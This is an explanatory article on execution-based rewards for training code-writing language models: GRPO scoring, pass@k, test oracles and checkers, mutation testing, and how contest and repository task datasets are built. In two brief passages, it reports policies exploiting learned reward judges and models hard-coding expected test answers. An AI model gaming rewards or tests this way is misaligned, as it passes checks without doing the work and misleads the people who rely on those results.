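# Execution-based rewards for code: unit tests, sandboxes and generated test suites

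## How running a program becomes a training reward

Execution-based rewards are a way of training language models to write code. The model writes a program, a computer runs it on inputs for which the trainers know the correct outputs, and the result is converted into a score. A training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. In supervised training, the older alternative, the model learns to imitate existing solutions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe reinforcement learning from unit tests (small automatic checks of what a program does) as a standard method for improving a language model's code after its general training on text.

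### One problem, one training step

A simple programming problem is to read a list of integers and print the largest. The text of the problem is the prompt given to the language model being trained. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Sampling tokens from those probabilities until the answer ends produces one complete answer, called a rollout. Because the sampling is random, two rollouts for the same prompt will usually differ. The trainer collects several rollouts for each problem, which are called a group. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every step, 512 in all.

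A rollout may contain a long stretch of reasoning before any code, so the first step is to extract the program from the surrounding text. DeepSeek-AI made this easier by asking the model to put its reasoning and answer in separate tags and adding a reward for following this format, weighted equally with the reward for correctness. The program then runs once per test case in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on time and memory. A test case is an input and a way to judge the output, which for this problem can be as simple as the expected number. The verifier is the whole procedure that turns a rollout into a number, and that number is the reward. The simplest scheme, the binary reward, gives 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, though some trainers use the fraction of tests passed.

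Suppose the group has four rollouts and one of them passes:

| Rollout | What the program does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scans the list, starting from its first number, and keeps the largest so far | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Does the same but starts from 0, so it prints 0 when every number is negative | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Crashes on a list with a single number | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Compares every pair of numbers and runs out of time on a long list | 0 | −0.58 |

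The last column comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the rollout scored than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group's G rollouts and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. In this group, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Program A gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead, but the signs, which set the direction of the update, stay the same. In general, if a share q of the group passes, each passing program gets √((1−q)/q) and each failing one gets −√(q/(1−q)). A rare success therefore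 gets a large advantage. If one program in a group of sixteen passes, it gets 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26.

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in A and lowers that of the tokens in B, C and D, in proportion to their advantages. When the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, GRPO gives every token in that answer the same advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the correct lines in program B along with that of the one faulty line.

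In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* uses, the quantity to maximize for each problem is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout i under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The ratio matters because trainers often generate programs in bulk. DeepSeek-AI produced 8,192 rollouts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so from the second update on, the policy was no longer quite the one that had written the programs. Clipping the ratio removes the incentive to push a rollout's probability further once it has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its advantage. The last term penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek-AI replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. Neither device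 is essential to the idea. Li and colleagues sampled fresh rollouts for every update, which holds the ratio at 1, and left the drift penalty out.

### Groups with no signal

If all four programs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the advantage formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so Li and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. All the advantages are then zero, as they are when all four programs pass. Since the advantage multiplies a rollout's whole contribution to the update, the group leaves the policy unchanged, apart from any effect of the drift penalty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a "silent group" and points out that the problem itself may be a perfectly good one, even though the sample contained no contrast between right and wrong programs.

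Silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, are common on very easy and very hard problems. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With sixteen rollouts, that happens about once in 33,000 groups at p = 0.5, but 85% of the time at p = 0.01 and 44% of the time at p = 0.95. A binary reward therefore provides little training signal on the hardest problems, and less on other problems as the policy masters them. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a modified version of GRPO, reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the update noisier.

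*DAPO*'s remedy is dynamic sampling. The trainer generates more groups than the batch needs, throws away the silent ones, and continues until the batch is full of groups with at least one pass and one failure. The discarded rollouts still cost computation, a price that *What Broke & Why* (2026) considers worth paying for training on mathematics. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts a number on a related procedure, in which the trainer keeps sampling one problem until both outcomes have appeared. The expected number of samples is

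$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

which is 3 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 100 for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. *DAPO* itself does not persist in this way. It draws a group of fixed size and moves on to another problem if the group is silent, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this confines training to problems of middling difficulty. Its own proposal is to spend more samples on the hard ones.

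Papers disagree on whether dynamic sampling saves time. *DAPO* reports reaching the same performance faster with it. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) agrees that it raises accuracy, by making training more stable, but finds that it makes training less efficient. The two papers may be counting different things. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that published results usually count learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps can be several times larger. *Learning from Hard Prompts* also derives that, on problems the policy solves less than half the time, the filter strengthens the average penalty on wrong answers more than the average reward for right ones. This is because right answers to hard problems are nearly always in mixed groups, whereas most wrong answers are in silent groups, which add only zeros to the average penalty until the filter removes them.

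### Measuring progress with pass@k

The usual score for a code model is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independently sampled programs passes all the tests. Pass@1 is therefore the chance that a single attempt works. To estimate the score, an evaluator samples n programs for a problem, counts the number c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

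The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. With 4 passes among 16 samples, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 72.8%. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 68.4% for pass@4 and underestimates pass@k on average.

Pass@1 and pass@16 can rank two policies in opposite orders. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, a policy that always solves the first and never the second would score 50% on both metrics. A policy that solves each problem 40% of the time would score 40% on pass@1 but above 99.9% on pass@16. Pass@1 measures how reliably a policy solves problems, while pass@16 is closer to a measure of how many it can solve at all. Reinforcement learning can improve pass@1 without improving pass@16 by making the policy more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally.

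Li and colleagues' experiments contain a mild case of this. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice with GRPO, once with a binary reward and once with the fraction of tests passed. The model trained on the fraction scored higher on pass@1 (40.9% vs. 40.6%) but lower on pass@16 (55.6% vs. 57.6%). With 403 test problems, these gaps amount to about one problem and about eight, so neither is strong evidence about the rewards. The reversal does show why a single value of k is a poor basis for comparing training methods.

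### History, 2022 to 2025

The early systems used small models and more complex training methods. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treated a 770-million-parameter language model as the policy and scored its programs at four levels: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test and +1.0 for one that passed every test. It then subtracted the score of the program the model wrote when it always chose the most likely token, a forerunner of GRPO's group average. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the test outcome and so supplied a value for each token. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) kept the four levels but switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), then a widely used general algorithm. Because a single score at the end of a program gave so little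 guidance, its system, PPOCoder, also rewarded structural similarity to a known correct program. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) criticized *CodeRL* for learning from programs collected in advance, and generated new ones throughout training. When an error message identified the line that caused the error, it also applied the penalty to that line. The gains were small in absolute terms. On APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems split evenly between training and testing, supervised training alone gave a pass@1 of 1.30% and the full method gave 1.45%. *CodeRL*'s better-known figure of 2.69% was obtained with an extra stage that repairs and regenerates programs after training.

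PPO needs a critic, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* simplified this with GRPO, which replaces the critic with the average score of a group of answers to the same problem, and applied it to mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO to train a large general-purpose model. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* applied it to mathematics, code and logic, with rewards set by fixed rules. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned to reason from those rewards alone.

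*DeepSeek-R1* also describes the source of its code rewards in some detail, though its figures reflect practice at the start of 2025. The coding data comprised 17,000 competition problems, with hidden tests for correctness and speed, and 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real GitHub issues, where the corrected code had to pass the project's unit tests. (A summary table in the same document gives 17,000 for the two kinds together.) The paper states the exact reward for the mathematics data, 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, but for the coding data it gives only the goal of passing all the tests, with no formula. Li and colleagues, at another developer, tested a reward that weights tests by difficulty instead of giving a single verdict. They credit the idea to the 2025 report on Xiaomi's MiMo model.

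### Why trainers run the code, and what a pass leaves open

A trainer could score programs without running them, either by comparing their text with a known solution or by training a second model as a judge. Le and colleagues point to earlier studies in which textual similarity correlated poorly with whether a program worked. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. Execution avoids both problems, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the rewards that are deterministic and independent of any model, whereas a learned judge's scores may drift as models change.

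It is also automatic and comparatively cheap. Liu and colleagues considered the cost of unit-test feedback negligible, at least compared with fields such as healthcare or driving, where a trial is expensive. But at *DeepSeek-R1*'s scale, rule-based scoring, which included running code, took enough time that DeepSeek-AI scheduled it to overlap with the generation of other rollouts.

Tests can miss errors because a program for the largest-number problem must work on every possible list, and a test suite contains only some of them. Program B failed because one test happened to contain only negative numbers. Without that test, B would pass. The rewards would become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1, so the update would reinforce the wrong program as strongly as the right one.

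Early on, Le and colleagues warned that a program that passes the example tests in a problem statement may still fail the hidden ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that even a program that passes the hidden tests might be incorrect. Both groups also noted that a model can occasionally hard-code the expected answers on MBPP, a set of short Python problems that includes each problem's three tests in the prompt. More tests help, but good ones are hard to produce in quantity. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, attribute this partly to problem statements that leave unusual inputs undefined, and partly to the lack of a reliable way to determine the right output when no trusted solution exists. The strength of a passing result as evidence of correctness therefore depends on the tests, but training gives the same reward of 1 whether that evidence is strong or weak.

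## What it means for a program to pass

A test case has an input $x$, a checker $c$ and, in most cases, some stored information $a$, such as the expected output. The trainer runs the program $f$ on $x$, and the checker returns 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if not. A program passes a suite of $n$ test cases if every run finishes within the limits on time and memory and

$$c(x_i,\ f(x_i),\ a_i) = 1 \quad \text{for every } i = 1,\dots,n$$

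For the largest-number problem, $a$ is the correct number and $c$ tests whether the output equals it. Some checkers need no expected output. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sorting program whose checker confirms that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. It has to confirm both, because a program that always returned an empty list would pass the order check.

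### Text, assertions and repository tests

In programming contests, a program reads its input as text and prints an answer, and the checker examines only this output. The same test cases therefore work for solutions in any programming language, although a careless comparison can fail a correct program because of a space at the end of a line.

An assertion is a line of test code that must evaluate to true, such as `assert largest([-3, -7]) == -3`. It calls one function directly and compares values instead of text, so spacing no longer matters. But the function must have exactly the name and arguments that the test uses, so the task description has to include them.

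Repository tests grade a change to an existing software project. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues, the model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and it writes a patch. The tests come from the change developers originally made to fix the problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes the two sets of tests that a patch must pass. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the original fix and pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after. Both sets are needed because a patch that passes the fail-to-pass tests could still break another feature, and an empty patch would pass all the pass-to-pass tests.

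A test can also fail before the fix for reasons that have little to do with the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a test file that imported a function, `to_bool`, which the original fix had introduced. Before the fix, the import crashed and none of the file's 21 tests could run. Afterwards, all 21 passed. This change showed that the function now existed, but not that each test could detect the bug.

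### The oracle problem

All these tests assume that someone or something can tell a right result from a wrong one. In software testing, this is called a test oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one is the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a function that accepts or rejects a program's observed behavior. It is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle lets wrong programs pass (false positives), and an incomplete one makes correct programs fail (false negatives). Even a sound and complete oracle cannot catch a bug if the tests lack an input that triggers it, such as the all-negative list that exposed program B.

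For contest problems, the usual oracle is a reference solution, a program that the trainers believe is correct. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs one on each new input and stores the output. In repositories, the old version of the software can serve as the oracle for behavior that should stay the same. Barr and colleagues note that regression testing, which looks for damage to existing features, relies on the assumption that the old version handles those features correctly. That assumption fails when the fix is meant to change the behavior that an old test checks.

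Without a trusted program, a tester can check a relation between several outputs. If a program computes $e^x$, its outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, and the tester does not need to know either value. Barr and colleagues call such relations metamorphic and treat them as partial oracles. The $e^x$ relation would catch many errors, but a program that always returns 1 also satisfies it. Checking for crashes is another partial oracle, since a crash is nearly always a fault whatever the task.

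A language model that writes a test with an expected output has to work out that output itself, which can be harder than writing a program to compute it, as Liu and colleagues point out in *HarnessLLM*. Checking a property of the output can be much easier, as with sorting. But a checker for the shortest path between two points must still be given the minimum length or compute it.

### Where exact comparison goes wrong

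Exact comparison accepts an output only if it matches the stored answer character for character. Each row below shows a correct result that this test would reject.

| Task | Stored answer | Also correct | What the checker must do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print any shortest path from 1 to 4 | 1 2 4 | 1 3 4 | Verify the path and compare its length with the shortest |
| Print the repeated numbers in any order | 3 7 | 7 3 | Sort both lists before comparing them |
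| Print the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 | Allow a small numerical error |
| Shuffle the list 1 2 3 | 2 3 1 | 3 1 2 | Check the contents, then the frequencies over many runs |
| Stop a date field from crashing on a huge year | 0-0-0 | The values that the user submitted | Check that the crash is gone and accept any reasonable result |

A checker written for one particular problem is called a special judge. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a contest site, have several valid answers, and HardTests reports that 25.4% of the problems in its dataset need a special judge. Storing every valid answer is rarely practical. For example, a problem that asks for an order in which to do ten independent jobs has 3,628,800 valid answers.

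Some problems have several valid answers, so a checker, or special judge, tests whether the program's output is one of them. Codeforces publishes a guide to writing checkers, with an example that asks for the heaviest path between two points. The same logic works for the shortest path. Suppose roads of equal length join 1–2, 2–4, 1–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and the program must find a shortest path from 1 to 4. The checker confirms that the path starts at 1 and ends at 4, that every step follows an existing road, and that the total length equals the length of the stored answer. Without the road check, it would accept "1 5 4", which has the right length but uses a nonexistent road from 1 to 5.

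A program might also find a valid path shorter than the stored one, which means the stored answer is wrong. A naive checker would mark the program wrong even though its answer is better. The Codeforces guide has a separate verdict, Fail, for cases the organizers need to investigate, and it recommends validating both answers with the same function before comparing them.

The order of these checks matters. Wang and colleagues use a language model to write their special judges, and they print one for a problem about paving a garden so that certain squares are connected and as few flowers as possible die. This judge compares the number of dead flowers with the stored minimum before it checks that the paving covers and connects the squares. A plan that paves nothing kills no flowers, so it beats the minimum and gets the Fail verdict, which is meant for errors in the stored answer. Wang and colleagues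 test each judge on the sample answer from the problem statement and send the judge back for revision if it rejects that answer. This catches some judges that are too strict, but a judge that accepted everything would pass.

**Order and spacing.** When the output can be in any order, the checker should sort both lists before comparing them. Converting them to sets would discard repetition and accept "3 7 7" in place of "3 7". Even when order matters, comparing character by character is usually too strict. The standard checkers that Wang and colleagues supply include one that ignores differences in spacing, one that ignores capitals in yes/no answers, and a strict full-text checker for problems where layout is part of the task.

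**Rounding.** Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the outputs of two correct programs can differ in the last digits. The usual checker accepts an output $y$ for a stored answer $a$ if either the absolute error $|y-a|$ or the relative error $|y-a|/|a|$ is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues provide versions with tolerances of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. The right tolerance depends on the problem. If the answer is a probability of $10^{-7}$ and the tolerance is $10^{-6}$, a program that prints 0 passes.

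**Time and randomness.** A function that returns the number of days until a deadline has a different correct answer each day, so a stored answer goes out of date. Barr and colleagues count environmental factors among the inputs to a test, which suggests fixing the clock as part of $x$. Fixing the random seed is less reliable, because two correct shuffling programs may produce different orders from the same seed. The checker can instead confirm that the output contains the original items, but a program that returns the list unchanged would also pass.

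Barr and colleagues describe statistical checks on the output of randomized programs. In 60,000 runs, a correct shuffle of three items should produce each of the six orders about 10,000 times, with a standard deviation of 91. A common faulty method, which swaps each item in turn with one chosen from the whole list, produces some orders about 8,889 times and others about 11,111 times. A checker that allows a deviation of 500 would almost always tell the two apart, but it requires many more runs than an ordinary unit test.

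**Names and messages missing from the task description.** The date field in the table comes from Django, a Python web framework. The only requirement in the issue is that the field should not crash on a very large year, month or day, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu point out that returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test. They propose asking whether the tests would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who had read the description but not the tests or the original fix. Using two language models as judges, they flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, as failing this standard.

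A more flexible checker solves the problem with the date field, but it cannot call a function without the right name. In the example from *SWE-Factory*, a correct solution that named the function `to_boolean` would fail with an import error. The task has to include the name, or the test has to reach the new code through an existing function. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that a loosened test may also accept wrong patches.

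### Time and memory limits

In algorithmic problems, a program that would eventually print the right answer can still fail by exceeding the time or memory limit. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from major programming competitions, includes these limits in the problem statement, along with the permitted range of inputs. Many of these problems would be trivial without limits, because a program could try every possibility.

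Wang and colleagues reproduce a problem in which a program must find the smallest number of colors needed to color a map of up to 35 countries so that no two neighboring countries match. The program has 8 seconds and 512 MB of memory. Four colors always suffice for an ordinary map, but there are $4^{35}$, or about $10^{21}$, ways to assign them to 35 countries. A program that checked a billion assignments per second could need more than 37,000 years. Its logic would be correct, but the time limit makes finding a faster method part of the task.

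A time limit has an effect only if the tests contain demanding inputs. Program D, which compares every pair of numbers to find the largest, finishes instantly on a list of ten. On a list of 200,000 it makes about 20 billion comparisons, while a single scan makes about 200,000. *AetherCode* warns that weak test suites miss programs that exceed the limit only in extreme cases. The limit also makes the verdict depend on the machine, since a program close to it may pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one.

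### Coverage and mutation testing

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Line coverage is the share of lines that run at least once, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of each decision that occur. Neither says whether the tests would notice a mistake. Suppose that the correct program for the largest-number problem is:

```python
best = xs[0]
for x in xs:
    if x > best:
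        best = x
print(best)
```

The single test [3, 9, 4] runs every line and makes the condition both true and false, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. But program B, which differs only in starting from 0, also prints 9.

Mutation testing more directly measures a test suite's ability to expose wrong programs. The tester makes small changes to a correct program, each meant to introduce a fault, and runs the tests on every resulting version, called a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it fails on it. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) defines the mutation score as the percentage of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. An equivalent mutant behaves just like the original program, so no test can kill it.

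| Mutant | Output for [3, 9, 4] (correct: 9) | Output for [−5, −2] (correct: −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Uses < in place of > | 3 | −5 |
| Skips the last number | 9 | −5 |
| Uses >= in place of > | 9 | −2 |

The last mutant is equivalent, because replacing the largest number with an equal one changes nothing. The test [3, 9, 4] kills one of the other three, for a score of 33%. Adding [−5, −2] raises the score to 100%, while coverage stays the same.

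The same gap appears in real software. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a SWE-bench task about missing values in a function that fits a curve to two columns of data. The test ran the function only on data with values missing from both columns at once, and an incorrect patch passed.

Studies disagree about how well coverage and mutation scores predict whether a test suite will detect real bugs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that coverage does not correlate strongly with a suite's effectiveness once the number of tests is held constant, but that killing mutants does correlate with finding real faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) cites a study of mostly human-written tests in which the correlation for mutants also largely disappeared after controlling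 for suite size. Its own experiment used about 101,000 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from correct code, mutation scores and some coverage measures were useful for comparing one model's tests with another's. When the code might already contain the bug, coverage was unreliable, and mutation testing could not be used because it requires a suite that passes on the original code, which rules out any test that exposes the bug.

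A trainer with a trusted reference solution is closer to the favorable case, but a policy's mistakes may look nothing like simple mutations such as a changed comparison sign. *SWE-ABS* (2026) therefore uses more realistic mutants. It first adds tests for code that the existing suite does not reach, then generates plausible but incorrect patches that the existing tests accept, and finally writes new tests to reject those patches.

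## Where coding problems and their tests come from

A training problem needs a statement, a set of tests and usually a trusted solution to compute the expected outputs. Contest websites publish many statements and solutions but few of their tests. Software repositories contain code, tests and human fixes, but someone has to get an old version of the software running before any of these are useful. A language model can write all three parts in almost any quantity, but they may be incorrect.

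### Contest archives

Programming contests suit execution-based rewards because their judges already grade programs by running them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected the APPS problems from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis (*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, 2021). *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, whose training problems combine newly scraped Codeforces material with two older collections. One of those, *CodeNet* (2021), holds 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 problems. *TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) merged APPS and CodeContests with problems newly crawled from four sites. About 70% of TACO's problems come from the two earlier datasets, so adding up the sizes of APPS, CodeContests and TACO would count many problems twice.

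| Dataset | Problems | Tests per training problem | Tests per test-set problem | Human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | about 5 | 21 | 232,421 reference solutions |
| CodeContests | 13,610 | 96 | 204 | about 920 submissions per training problem, right and wrong |
| TACO | about 26,400 | 52 | 202 | 1.5 million correct Python programs |

(The 5 for APPS follows from its total of 131,777 tests and the average of 21.2 that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the test half.)

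In all three datasets, the training problems have far fewer tests than the problems set aside for evaluation. This matters little in supervised training, where tests mainly score the finished model, but it matters more in reinforcement learning, where the training tests produce the reward. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* also describes a filter, applied only to the validation and test problems, that removes problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests. The filter removes problems whose tests all have the same answer too, so that a program cannot pass by always printing "YES".

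Scraped problems need a lot of cleaning. Wang and colleagues removed 14% of CodeContests before writing new tests for it. Some of these problems had no statement or no correct submission, others made no sense without an image, and a few were April Fools' jokes. Li, Fu and colleagues reran solutions that the websites had marked as correct and dropped those that failed, for example by exceeding time or memory limits.

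### Why trainers cannot use the judges' own tests

Contest organizers write thorough tests, but *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that the tests for most problems were proprietary and impossible to scrape. Codeforces shows tests after a contest ends, but it cuts off any longer than about 400 characters. That is too short for a list of 200,000 numbers, the kind of input that exposes a slow program such as program D. Scrapers therefore collect mostly small tests, which check a program's logic but not its speed.

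CodeContests fills some of the gap by mutating existing test inputs. A script changes an integer slightly or swaps some characters, then runs 30 correct solutions on the new input and keeps it if all 30 give the same output. The script stops after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. These small changes leave short inputs short, so they do little to expose slow programs. TACO uses the same agreement check, but GPT-4 writes the inputs. Newer sets such as HardTests and CodeContests+ use programs written by language models to generate larger and more targeted inputs.

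A trainer could instead submit every rollout to the website and use its verdict as the reward. To check the quality of their tests, He and colleagues submitted programs this way, but they found it far too slow for reinforcement learning. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) mention in *AGNOSTICS* that a single training run may test 150,000 programs. If a website accepted one submission every ten seconds, that would take about 17 days, and each policy update would be delayed until a batch of verdicts came back.

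Without the judges' tests, a trainer needs a reference solution to compute the expected outputs for new tests. He et al. collected problems from 13 platforms, had at least one reference solution for 68% of them, and discarded the rest.

### Function-level problems

LeetCode, a practice site for programming interviews, asks for a single function instead of a complete program. To build *LeetCodeDataset*, Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) started with the site's 3,115 Python problems. They took reference solutions from public GitHub repositories and submitted them to LeetCode to confirm they were correct, which is practical for one program per problem. They then prompted a language model to write test inputs, and prompted it again for harder ones, for an average of more than 100 inputs per problem. They ran the reference solutions on these inputs to get the expected outputs. The whole process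 worked for 2,869 problems, or 92%.

The dataset excludes problems that require several functions, because the code that judges them is unavailable. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs cannot show how a program's running time grows with input size, which would require tests tailored to each algorithm. A slow but correct function may therefore pass. The dataset can also grow only slowly, because LeetCode adds about 350 problems a year.

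*KODCODE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit by having language models write the problems. The prompts drew on existing contest problems, code for standard algorithms, and Python library documentation. GPT-4o then wrote a solution and a set of tests for each problem. The researchers kept the pair only if the solution passed and the tests ran every branch of it. Otherwise, GPT-4o rewrote both from scratch, up to ten attempts in all, because a faulty test would reject even a correct solution.

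This produced 279,000 verified problems with an average of 7.5 tests each. A model then rewrote some questions as functions to complete, keeping the old solutions and tests, which added 168,000 entries for a total of 447,000. *SecPI* (2026), which uses the dataset to train models to write secure code, reports 487,000 entries in the released version.

Self-verification lacks an independent solution to check against. Xu and colleagues discarded questions after ten failed attempts, which removed 4% of their simplest questions and 57% of those modeled on CodeContests. They suggest that the discarded questions were probably flawed, but their check on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, points to another explanation. The method accepted solutions to only 190 of 381 problems, and 189 of those solutions passed the benchmark's own tests. Because these were real contest problems,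 GPT-4o's limits probably account for most of the rejections. Self-verification kept accurate solutions here but lost half the problems, probably the harder half.

### Inventing and altering problems

*rStar-Coder* (2025) starts from 37,754 human-written problems, each with at least one reference solution. A language model reads a problem and its solution, identifies the technique involved, and writes a new problem that requires the same skill. According to the paper's abstract, the final dataset has 418,000 problems. The new problems have no trusted solutions, and some may be unsolvable, so the pipeline screens them by comparing candidate solutions with one another. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* describes a larger set of nearly 800,000 tasks with reasoning, code and tests. The size of such a set is a weak guide to its value, because a model can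 write easy variations of the same problem indefinitely.

Altering a problem is safer than inventing one, since the original tests still apply. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues wanted to train models in less common languages such as Fortran and Julia, but the MBPP problems test Python functions. In one problem, the function must identify non-prime numbers, and the tests assert that it returns False for 2 and True for 10. A language model rewrote the task as a program that reads a number and prints "True" or "False", and turned the assertions into pairs of input and output text, so the same tests work in any language. The rewritten problem must specify details that a function call leaves implicit, such as the number of decimal places and whether commas or new lines separate the values.

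### Turning a repository change into a task

Contest problems are self-contained, whereas most software work involves changing a large existing project. Such projects already contain many small tasks with known answers, because developers often fix a bug and add tests for it in the same pull request, a proposed change that others review before merging it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, describe how to convert these changes into training tasks, and later work follows much the same steps:

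1. Select repositories and changes. Pan and colleagues required more than 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), 500 pull requests and 100 contributors, which left 358 Python repositories and 64,689 candidate tasks. The threshold in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a newer language model, is much lower, at more than 10 stars and at least two merged pull requests.
2. Split each pull request into a fix patch, which changes the software, and a test patch, which adds or changes tests. The policy receives the issue and the old code. The fix patch serves as the reference solution, and the test patch supplies the new tests.
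3. Build an environment in which the old version runs, with the right versions of all the libraries it depends on. Older projects are especially difficult, because newer libraries may no longer work with them.
4. Run the tests before and after the fix. *MEnvAgent* (2026) requires the same fail-to-pass pattern as SWE-bench, as evidence that the environment reproduces the bug.
5. Repeat the runs and discard tasks whose results change. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and the results are the same across runs.

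The last step matters because an unstable test can look like a perfect one. A test that passes at random half the time has a 25% chance of failing before the fix and passing after it. With three runs before and three after, the chance that it fails the first three and passes the last three is only 1.6%.

Pan and colleagues set a looser condition for the fourth step, requiring only that the fixed code pass more tests than the original. A fix that repaired three tests and broke one would meet it. They set up the environments semi-manually for 11 of the 358 repositories and ended with 2,438 tasks. These are 3.8% of the candidates, but that figure understates the share that would survive validation, because they never tried the other 347 repositories. The work took about 200 hours of human labor and 10,000 core-hours, and the environments occupy 6 terabytes. Per surviving task, that is about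 5 minutes of labor, 4 core-hours and 2.5 gigabytes. The set is narrow, with nearly a third of the tasks from the data-analysis library pandas.

### Automating the supply of environments

Later projects use language models for the setup. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), an agent (a language model that can run commands and respond to the results) builds environments for some of a repository's pull requests. The remaining pull requests reuse the nearest existing environment, and the pipeline discards any that fail their tests there. Each repository contributes 19 tasks on average. Reusing environments saves a great deal of computation, though some of the discarded pull requests must be sound tasks that only needed a different library version.

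*daVinci-Env* (2026) describes several efforts to scale up the SWE-bench method. SWE-rebench applies it to a broader set of repositories to produce thousands of tasks, and SWE-Universe crawls and filters GitHub for candidates. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses SWE-rebench's method to build environments from real pull requests. Laboratories describe similar pipelines in their technical reports. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, describes collecting a large set of issues with matching pull requests and filtering them with fixed rules and language models. Its system works out how to install each project and generates the test commands. A language model then writes code to read the test results, whose format differs between programming languages. The report also describes synthetic tasks for agents that work in a terminal.

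Tasks can be created without a reported issue. A trainer can break working code and keep the broken version if an existing test now fails. This turns the mutants of mutation testing into bug-fixing problems, and SWE-smith, a 2025 system, takes a similar approach. *ProgramGym* (2026) has the policy reproduce an entire program. Its pipeline builds the original from source, extracts the documentation, and assigns each part of the program to an agent that writes tests of that part's outward behavior. Because the original still runs, it can supply the expected result for any new input.

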